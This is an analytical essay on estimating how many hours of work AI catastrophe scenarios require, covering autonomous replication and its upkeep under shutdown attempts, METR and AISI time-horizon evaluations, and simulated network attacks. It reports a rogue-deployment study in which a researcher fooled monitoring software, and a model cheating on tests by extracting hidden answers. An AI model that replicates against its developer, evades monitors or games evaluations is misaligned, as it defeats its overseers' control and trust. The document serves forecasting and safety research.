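An estimator who assumes a month of running would publish 180 hours, and one who assumes a year would publish 1,140. Upkeep exceeds set-up after S/r weeks, which is five weeks here. From then on, an error in r changes the total more than the same percentage error in S. Doubling r adds 1,040 hours to the total for a year, compared with the 100 hours that doubling S adds to any of the totals.

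S and r also affect each other. Suppose 20 more hours of set-up make the installation sturdier and save two hours of upkeep a week. The total for a month rises from 180 to 192 hours, but the total for a year falls from 1,140 to 1,056. The amount of set-up worth doing therefore also depends on how long the system is meant to last.

Upkeep includes earning the rent, so r depends on prices as well as on skill. If m is the weekly maintenance in hours, c the weekly cost of the computers and w what the system earns per hour of work, then

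r = m + c/w

With 10 hours of maintenance, computers at $600 a week and earnings of $60 an hour, r is 20 hours, as in the table. If the system can earn only $20 an hour, r doubles to 40, even though the work is no harder. A single copy working around the clock at human speed supplies 168 hours a week, so it runs out of money if r is higher than that. More copies help only if each earns more than its own computers cost.

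### Upkeep and the time horizon

The totals in the table are not comparable with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. If upkeep consists of separate one-hour jobs, a year of it is 1,040 short tasks rather than one long one. A system with a horizon of a few hours could do most of them, but it would find it harder to avoid every failure that it cannot undo.

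Let q be the chance that a single job goes wrong in a way that ends the operation, and suppose the jobs are independent. The chance of lasting a year is then (1 − q)¹⁰⁴⁰. For this to be one half, q must be about 0.00067, or one job in 1,500. METR does not publish horizons even for a 99% success rate, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A rate of one fatal failure in 1,500 jobs would be much harder to measure. Most failures would not be fatal, and the time spent repairing them is part of r.

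Upkeep may also not divide into short, separate jobs. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An installation could easily get into that state after a year of hurried repairs. The longest job that cannot be handed to someone without the context might then take days, even if the average job takes an hour.

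### Opposition

The calculation has so far assumed that nobody tries to stop the system. In reality, companies that rent out computers can close accounts, payment firms look for fraud, and the police may investigate. Such opposition makes ordinary upkeep slower, which raises r. A successful shutdown also sends the system back to the beginning. If one happens every D weeks on average, the work over a long period comes to

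r + S/D hours per week

With a shutdown every 13 weeks, the invented values give about 28 hours a week instead of 20. Over a year the system has to set itself up four times, which raises the total from 1,140 to 1,440 hours. If the opposition also doubles r, the total rises to 2,480 hours.

A second set-up may not take as long as the first, because a system that has kept some of its money starts with an advantage, but defenders who have caught it once know better what to look for. D and the increase in r depend on how hard other people try, which an estimator cannot learn by timing a skilled worker on each step.

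### METR's 20-hour judgment

METR assessed this scenario in November 2025, when it examined OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, projected the horizon OpenAI's models might reach within six months, and then asked whether a system at that level could replicate. It did not add up the scenario's steps.

METR estimated the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For the projection, the researchers drew many plausible combinations of the current horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. They started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release. For each future date, they took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

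The projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no exceptionally large increase in computing power. METR believed that most other projection methods would give results below 20 hours, and it judged that even 20 hours was less than a system would need for replication. The 20 hours are therefore not an estimate of the work in the scenario, and METR did not name a level that would be high enough.

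METR listed five software jobs that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours, as examples of work beyond its projection. One was setting up a service that runs a language model and keeps working when hardware fails. METR did not describe this as part of replication, but a system that depends on rented computers might well need it. If so, this one part of the set-up would take more than 20 hours, which fits METR's judgment. This is weak support, because the task was hypothetical and nobody had measured how long it takes, and METR acknowledged that some versions might take less than 20 hours. A system could also use a cruder installation and spend more time on upkeep.

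Two other jobs on the list did exist: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version failed all five attempts at each.

METR based its judgment on replication mainly on how earlier AI systems had performed in practice. Those systems could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when time horizons were already about an hour, AI made experienced open-source programmers little or no more productive, even on short tasks. Replication would be messier still, because law enforcement and fraud teams would be working against the system. METR expected it to require much greater reliability in much more complex operations.

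This whole-task comparison accounts for opposition, which a sum could include only through guesses at r and D. The vending machine is also a closer comparison than it looks, since the system has to keep a small business running rather than solve a problem once. But a reader who doubts the comparison has no figure to change, and the argument does not show whether the answer would change at 25 hours or only at 2,500.

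METR would also have had trouble recognising a system with a 20-hour horizon. To estimate the longest horizon its tests could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR suspected were faulty, and it considered both figures biased upwards.

### What followed

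In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but models soon caught up with the larger set. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true value could already have been well above 20. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this result does not refute it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had about half the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but the danger of replication hardly depends on which company built the model.

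On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's tests could therefore no longer reliably show whether a system was above or below 20 hours.

The next OpenAI model that METR evaluated made this plain. In June METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting the hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how the researchers scored these attempts:

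| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating as success had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only to 3 hours 50 minutes, but now it raised a model's estimate from below 20 hours to far above 20.

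It isn't obvious whether the tricks should count as successes in this scenario. A system that replicates against its developer's wishes can break rules and still succeed, which is a reason to count a trick that works. But the tricks exploited weaknesses in a test, and a rented computer contains no hidden answer. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it reached no conclusion about replication.

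METR's closest later judgment concerns a related scenario, a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs inside an AI company without people's knowledge or permission. The *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier ones to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

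Set-up takes far fewer hours in this scenario, because the company already owns the computers, has installed the model and pays the bills. The agents could not last against determined defenders. The study also found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary will do, which upkeep requires once somebody opposes it.

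How much opposition the agents would meet depends on what the defenders monitor. In one part of the study, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. That would have made r and D completely different with no change in the researcher's skill.

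These findings carry over only partly to replication outside a company. There the system would have to find its own money and computers, but the defenders would not own the machines it ran on and so could not simply switch them off. METR's recent work has concentrated on what happens inside companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate guidance on alignment, on whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and on how much AI speeds up the growth of capabilities, but it has no separate heading for replication.

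### Benchmark hours and real work

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's tests. Faisal reports time horizons of a working week, or 40 hours, from this update. That is twice the 20 hours in METR's 2025 argument, so the argument no longer rules out replication. This doesn't show that these systems can replicate, because METR never claimed that 20 or 40 hours would be enough. The argument now rests on the gap between benchmarks and messy real work.

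TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports internal OpenAI figures that give better evidence about that gap. In October 2026, agents completed without human help 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' 50% horizon on this work would be roughly three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the error is growing.

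A horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests must be compared with a threshold on the same scale. METR's 20 hours referred to performance on those tests, and METR already judged it too low, partly because of the gap between the tests and real work. Reducing the horizon of today's best systems to three hours to allow for that gap, and then comparing it with 20 hours, would count the gap twice. If the gap has widened since 2025, as Naam argues, the threshold should be higher than it was, but the data from OpenAI do not show by how much.

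OpenAI's figures also suggest that, without opposition, agents might find it harder to start a system than to watch over one that is already running. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but did much worse at launching them. They completed only 25% of the work on software for running models and serving them to users, which is close to the installation part of the scenario.

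The study of rogue deployments suggests the opposite, because its agents could start a deployment but not keep it going. The results probably differ because nobody at OpenAI tries to sabotage a training run, and a colleague can step in when an agent misses a problem. A system on its own would have neither advantage. In the invented example, a week's upkeep takes 20 jobs, so even a 79% success rate would mean about four failures a week, and the system would have to notice and repair each of them itself.

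## A 32-step simulated network attack estimated at 20 hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take 20 human hours. This case has both a fixed list of steps and a published total. None of the earlier totals came from adding up a complete list of steps. The SolarWinds study multiplied people by weeks, RAND described attackers' budgets, and METR judged replication as a whole.

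AISI can also check this total directly by timing a security professional as they carry out the attack on its simulated network, which nobody can do for the SolarWinds hack.

### What a cyber range is

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI systems can practice attacking without harming anyone. In AISI's ranges, experts have arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so the attacker has to work through them in order. The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four subnetworks, according to AISI. The attacker starts with access to the network and tries to gain control of all of it.

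AISI had previously relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, a common exercise in security competitions in which the player exploits a weakness in a small system to recover hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced AI systems. They also test each skill separately, whereas an attacker on a range has to use the results of one step in the next. A time estimate for a range can therefore include some of the work between steps, if the estimator thinks of it.

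AISI's announcement doesn't give hours for each step, so the 20-hour estimate could be a sum of 32 figures or a single judgment of the whole attack. If the estimators helped build the range, they already knew the route through it and may have allowed too little time for finding it.

### Steps completed and hours completed

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

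A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, one more than in the earlier results covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 65% for three successes and 26 to 88% for six, so Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had never finished it, which makes a real improvement more likely.

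Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs, or roughly 220 in total. Three runs completed all 32 steps, accounting for 96 of that total. The other seven runs did not finish and averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Claude Opus 4.6's average.

Twenty-two steps are 69% of 32, but they need not contain 69% of the work. The share of the hours in the first 22 steps is

(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₂₂) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₃₂)

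This equals 69% only if the first 22 steps take as long on average as the last ten. The table shows other cases, using invented step times that add up to 20 hours in each case.

| Each of the first 22 steps | Each of the last 10 steps | Hours in the first 22 | Share of the 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87 minutes | 5.5 | 28% |
| 37.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 13.75 | 69% |
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 18.3 | 92% |

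Knowing all 32 step times would still not be enough to look up the share for the average run. In the first row, if none of the seven failed runs got past step 22, they completed about 4.4 hours of work each, while the three successful runs completed 20 hours each. The average over all ten is then about 9.1 hours, or 46%, not the 28% in the table.

A run's percentage score can also depend on the unit used to measure progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those rather than by individual steps.

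Human hours are also a poor guide to where a model will stop. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A step that a model can't do will stop it whether that step takes a person ten minutes or ten hours. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computing, so the test didn't show how it would handle the industrial ones.

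For a catastrophe scenario, the number of finished runs is more informative than the average number of steps completed, because the damage comes from the end state. If this task were typical of 20-hour tasks, one version of Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon below 20 hours and the other would have one above. AISI had only two ranges, so it did not calculate time horizons from them.

### What the 20 hours leave out

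The simulated attack begins after the break-in, when most of the work is already done, according to the SolarWinds study. This partly explains why the study's lower bound of 10,000 hours is 500 times the 20-hour estimate. Other causes include the number of victims, which was about a hundred in the SolarWinds case and is one here.

The simulated network, The Last Ones, has no security staff and none of the defensive software that companies often install. In the replication scenario, each successful shutdown sent the system back to its set-up. A defender who noticed a network intruder could similarly force it to start again by closing off its route, but the 20-hour estimate includes no time for such restarts.

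The simulated attacker also loses nothing by setting off alarms, so it can try one thing after another as fast as possible. The intruders at FireEye, by contrast, visited only occasionally, for a few hours at a time. To include that sort of caution, an estimator would have to lengthen many of the 32 steps rather than just add another.

With these omissions, 20 hours is probably too low for a real attack on a similar company. But an attacker who doesn't care which company it hits can look for the easiest of thousands of networks, which isn't possible in the range. In April, AISI judged Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once somebody had provided access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

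### Zero Energy

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which fills some of these gaps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that automated protection ran on its computers, although no person or AI system responded to alerts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

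Two models solved the hardened network simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had done best on The Last Ones in an AISI comparison described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at following a planted 20-hour route evidently did not carry over to a hardened network where it had to find its own route.

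A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended, though they still had no login details. This left them less to do than the design called for, so a human-hours estimate based on the design would overstate what they did. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the estimated hours for each would show how many the break-in adds, which the total for The Last Ones leaves out.

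The figures that Help Net Security takes from AISI's technical report are running times and costs, not human hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These running times are a poor measure of the work in the attack, because GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long with the same network and goal. They also varied between runs of the same model, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median.

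Converting a model's running time into human hours requires knowing the model's speed, as in the formula from the SolarWinds study. If both models worked at five times human speed, their running times would convert to 77 and 213 human hours for the same job. That speed must be wrong for at least one model, and the running times don't show which.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. This doesn't supply a figure either, because it is calendar time for a team of unstated size and measures the defenders' work.

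Zero Energy would be harder to estimate by adding up steps than The Last Ones, because it has no planted route and so had no list of steps until the models found a way through. An expert could now list the steps that worked and estimate the hours for each. But according to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools along the way. The expert's list would leave out experiments that led nowhere, although a human attacker would have needed time for them too.

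Zero Energy still doesn't show how the models would fare against people actively defending a network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

### Timed tasks and estimated tasks

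Knowing how long people have taken on similar work helps in estimating the hours for an attack step. AISI has a separate suite of short cybersecurity tasks for this purpose, which contains 95 tasks according to Digital Watch. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It says those estimates could be too high or too low.

Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, where they are most needed for estimating a scenario. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. The longest takes 12 hours, compared with the 20 hours AISI estimates for The Last Ones.

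AISI uses the suite to calculate time horizons at 80% success. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Both results depend on the task times, but if every task really takes twice as long as AISI assumes, the horizons are also twice as long and the doubling time is unchanged.

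The doubling time does change if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the assumed time is related to the true time t by

assumed time = a × tᵇ

If b is below one, the longest tasks are the most underestimated, and a true doubling time of D months looks like D/b months. With b at 0.8, horizons that double every four months would seem to double every five. AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is a good test of whether the trend depends on a single model, but it can't reveal this kind of error because it keeps the task times fixed.

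The suite is also too easy to measure the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI would need longer tasks to measure such models, and those are the most expensive to time.

### The fastest team in the competition

Human times are easier to get from competitions, because organisers often record when the first team solved each puzzle. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists first solve time as one measure that security benchmarks use to represent human performance.

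Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, relied on such times when he applied METR's method to five collections of tasks, 552 in all and most of them very short. He had competition records only for the 40 puzzles in CyBench, which the first teams had solved in between 2 minutes and 25 hours. He did some very short tasks himself, and the other times were estimates, mostly made with the help of a language model. Peters is a software engineer and writes that he relied more on AI as the tasks became longer and more complex.

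He found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. He suspected that much of the gap might come from using competition times, since the world's best teams are likely to be much faster than the professionals METR hired.

A first solve time would be low even if the teams were ordinary, because it is the shortest of many times. Suppose the teams' times follow a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of two. The fastest of ten teams would then typically take about a third of the median time, and the fastest of a hundred would take less than a fifth. A popular competition would therefore produce shorter first solve times than an obscure one for equally hard puzzles.

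The record also measures elapsed time rather than human hours. A recorded time of 25 hours could mean 100 human hours, if a team of four worked together on the puzzle throughout, or 2, if the team spent the first 23 hours on other puzzles and one member then solved this one. Peters acknowledges that teams may work on puzzles in parallel or one after another. This can make the recorded time too high or too low, whereas selecting the fastest team always lowers it.

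The bias extended beyond the 40 puzzles, because Peters used CyBench tasks as reference points when he estimated the times for two other collections of competition puzzles, 150 tasks in all. If the reference points were too low, those estimates probably were too. This is the shared error c from the formula for the error of a sum, so estimating more tasks would not reduce it. When a reader objected that the CyBench times were hard to compare with other human times, Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for his low horizons.

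There are probably other reasons too. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times in the hardest collections, a tight limit for puzzles that had taken teams many hours. Peters also thought models might be worse at this kind of work, since one wrong step can ruin an attack and the attacker often gets little feedback about what went wrong.

### The study with ten professionals

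Peters began a follow-up with Jack Payne. They planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile these with the competition records where both existed. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. In *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, the group advertised for professionals it would pay to contribute real timing data.

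The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes the task times as estimates that the professionals calibrated, so many of them are probably not measured times.

Lyptus found a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Three hours is about 30 times the six minutes in Peters's first study. The best-performing model in that study came out in April 2025, ten months before Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At Lyptus's doubling rate, a horizon would grow only about 3.4-fold in ten months, from six minutes to about 20, which is roughly a ninth of the three hours Lyptus found.

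Better human times may explain part of this factor of nine, but much else changed. Lyptus added newer collections of tasks, and the most recent models it tested did better than its trend predicted. The horizon also depends heavily on the limits placed on a model. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as much as it would in ten months of progress at the usual pace, with no change in any human time.

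Neither The Decoder's report on the Lyptus study nor AISI's post on its short tasks compares estimated and measured times for the same tasks. AISI has timings for over a third of its suite, so it could ask experts who haven't seen them to estimate how long those tasks take. It could also time professionals on The Last Ones. Ten people working on the range for 20 hours each would cost $20,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. AISI would then have to decide how to count those who gave up or ran out of time. There might be many, since only about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded.

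## The claim that a catastrophe takes at least a year of work

A forecaster may not need an exact total if even a very low estimate of the hours in a catastrophe is far beyond what AI systems can do. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, uses this reasoning. Its author presumably works at METR, since the post calls METR's test tasks "our" tasks. The post defines a catastrophe as 100 million deaths, or something worse, caused by AI systems acting on their own, which excludes harm by people who use AI as a weapon.

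### From one work-year to five calendar years

The author judges that a catastrophe would probably take many decades of skilled human labour, or even centuries, but uses only one work-year, or 2,000 hours, as a lower bound. The author infers from this that an AI system would need a time horizon of at least 2,000 hours. Systems at the time had a horizon of about 2 hours, a factor of 1,000 short. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings, and horizons were doubling roughly every six months, so it would take about five years.

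The lower bound is easy to accept if it refers to human hours. The SolarWinds operation killed nobody, yet the SolarWinds study's minimum of 10,000 hours equals five work-years, and its figure of 64,000 hours equals 32.

The author asks whether AI could become dangerous within six months, which would require five years of progress in that time. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth 9 to 15 months of progress, so about five such breakthroughs would have to arrive almost at once.

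That conversion is doubtful. The author cites the research group Epoch AI for a 10- to 50-fold gain in computing efficiency from transformers, and for threefold yearly growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). At that rate, the gain from transformers equals 2.1 to 3.6 years of growth. Getting roughly 9 to 15 months requires dividing by three, on the grounds that algorithms account for a third of progress, but that makes sense only if the threefold growth comes from algorithms alone. Otherwise, about two breakthroughs the size of the transformer would be enough. The author also suspected that the figure was too low. Still, two such breakthroughs in six months would be extraordinary, and the transformer itself took two years to lead to a large model such as GPT-2.

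The post puts the chance that AI systems reach a one-year horizon within six months at under 2%, or about 3% after allowing for unknown factors. The most likely route would be a sudden leap in programming ability that let AI systems take over AI research.

### The longest indivisible piece

Drake Thomas, who was on Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024, replied that he also put the chance of a large AI catastrophe in the next six months below 5%, but didn't find the time horizon a convincing reason. He pointed out that AI systems can already do plenty of jobs that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. At 1,000 words an hour, that would take one writer 500 work-years. A system with a two-hour time horizon can do it because it can write a million short stories without remembering one while it writes the next.

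The relevant quantity is therefore the longest indivisible piece, the longest part of the job that workers cannot share out if they lack each other's context. In the SolarWinds calculation, its length L limited how quickly many copies of a system could finish. Here it determines how capable each copy has to be:

required time horizon ≈ L, where L is at most W

W is again the total work in human hours. The one-year argument uses a lower bound for W as a lower bound for the horizon, but a large W is compatible with almost any L. In the billion-word example, W is a million hours and L is perhaps one hour.

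The author's cautious choice of one year may make up for this. If a catastrophe takes 30 work-years, a one-year horizon is still necessary as long as one indivisible piece takes a year, a thirtieth of the work. But whether there is such a piece depends on the structure of the job, which the post does not discuss.

METR's own rules support Thomas. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text doesn't count as one long task either, because many people could each search a portion. In a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a system can replace, meaning work in which each part can't start until the previous one is finished.

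The parody *METR Time Horizon 2.0* shows what can happen when someone ignores such limits. It applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel on 23 tasks, timed by how long they take an unaided person, and finds a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks (2,160 hours), which is already past the one-year threshold.

Thomas doubted that a catastrophe requires any year-long task that can't be split into shorter ones, or that such tasks exist at all. He thought it plausible that the first systems with a reliable one-month horizon would be no more limited by task length than humans are, and unlikely but possible that a one-week horizon would be enough. His example of a catastrophe was coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure around the world. He saw the main obstacles as programming skill, the ability to follow a reasonable plan without blundering, access to unmonitored computers, and alignment, meaning whether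 the system would attempt such attacks. He expected the ability to follow a plan to depend most on the time horizon.

Another reader asked Thomas whether he meant the horizon METR measures or the "True Time Horizon". Thomas said he was thinking more of the second, though he also found the claim fairly plausible for well-defined AI research tasks. His figure of a month is therefore mostly about real work, and readers can't take it directly from METR's chart.

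### Workers who each stay for T hours

The objection is hard to use without a way to find L, the length of the longest indivisible piece. One proposed test estimates L as the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish the job if each worked on it for only T hours. Unlimited people could finish some jobs by blind trial and error, so a stricter version caps the total labour at about 100 times what the job normally takes.

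A simple model shows what limits T. Suppose every newcomer needs u hours to understand what the others have done and spends the rest of the time making progress. The total labour is then

W × T / (T − u)

With u at 8 hours, people who stay for 40 hours need 25% more labour than a single worker would. People who stay for 10 hours need five times as much, and people who stay for 8 hours make no progress. L is therefore just above 8 hours, whether the job takes 200 hours or 200,000. The model leaves out single problems that take a long time to solve, such as a fault that takes a week to find.

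Some work passes the test with a short T. If a team is rewriting an existing program with a full set of automatic checks, each newcomer can pick one failing check, fix the fault and leave. Searching software for weaknesses also divides well, because different people can look in different places. That helps Thomas's case, since his example probably involves a lot of searching.

An experiment in late 2018 came close to running the test with T at ten minutes. In it, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each programmer read the notes and code that earlier ones had left, worked for ten minutes and handed the problem to somebody new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved only four.

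Many of the failures are weak evidence about L, because 15 of the 40 problems never had more than five players. The longest chain is better evidence. Forty-one players spent almost seven hours on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, because ten minutes was very little time to find it. One participant recalled that reading the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took the full ten minutes, and that progress was best when somebody had left a clear next step. The players might have become better at leaving one with practice, but adding more people did not help with a mistake that each of them had too little time to understand.

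### Splitting the work is also work

The main dispute is whether such difficulties grow with the size of a project. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a forecaster who now works at METR, argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Finding out why one software test fails may take an hour, and several people cannot usefully share the work. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as making a simple browser game, affect each other so much that one person is probably still the fastest. A month-long job divides fairly well, and teams can nearly always split jobs of several work-years. The forecaster suspects that most large software projects are made up of tasks that take a few weeks each. If this were true of every project, a system that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size.

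A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the threshold even lower. The reader suggested that once a coordinating system can handle tasks of a certain length, it should be able to split any project into pieces it can manage, and that eight hours might be enough for most tasks.

But somebody has to divide the project into assignments, and this may be the longest piece. The forecaster doubts that the extreme version would fully work, because people on well-organised projects still benefit from an understanding of the whole project that no list of assignments captures. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might take two months. That is only a guess, but if it is right, L is about 330 hours, however short the assignments are.

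The estimate for a catastrophe depends on how planning time grows with the size of the project. If planning always took a third of the work, a project of 30 work-years would need ten work-years of planning, and the one-year lower bound would be far too low. But an overall plan can leave the details of each part to other people, so the share of the plan that one person has to keep in mind probably shrinks as projects grow, at an unknown rate.

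Debugging could also be the long step. Even a good plan may not be enough for a repair job of the kind METR gives as its typical long task, because the planner cannot foresee the faults.

The best evidence for Thomas comes from software. According to Planned Obsolescence, by early 2026 agents had written a browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer), jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but the agents produced them when the best measured horizon was only about 12 hours. In these cases the total hours were clearly a poor guide to the horizon a system needed. However, both jobs came with exact specifications, so an agent could check its progress at every step. An operation against people who are trying to stop it offers far fewer ways to check progress, which makes it harder for one worker to pick up where another left off.

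### How far an error in the hours moves the date

Suppose the horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months. It reaches a required length R after

D × log₂(R / h) months

If the real requirement is k times smaller than R, the date comes forward by

D × log₂(k) months

and if it is k times larger, the date moves back by the same amount. With D at six months, a factor of ten shifts the date by 20 months. The table starts from the 2 hours in the LessWrong post and shows when the horizon would reach five possible thresholds. The last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's latest update.

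| Required horizon | Doublings from 2 hours | Wait at 6 months each | Wait at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 hours (SolarWinds total) | 15.0 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 6.4 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 40 hours (one work-week) | 4.3 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 8 hours (one workday) | 2.0 | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

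The date depends on the logarithm of the hours, so even a large change in the hours moves it fairly little. The first and last thresholds differ by a factor of 8,000, yet their dates are only six and a half years apart at the slower pace. Replacing a year with a month, as in Thomas's objection, brings the date forward by a little under two years, which is a lot for a policy that must be ready in time.

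An error in h has the same effect as one in R. Kwa says that the error bars on METR's horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which shifts the date by one doubling time either way. The kind of work matters more, because horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If the longest piece of a scenario were such work, the date would be 32 to 40 months later, assuming horizons double every six months.

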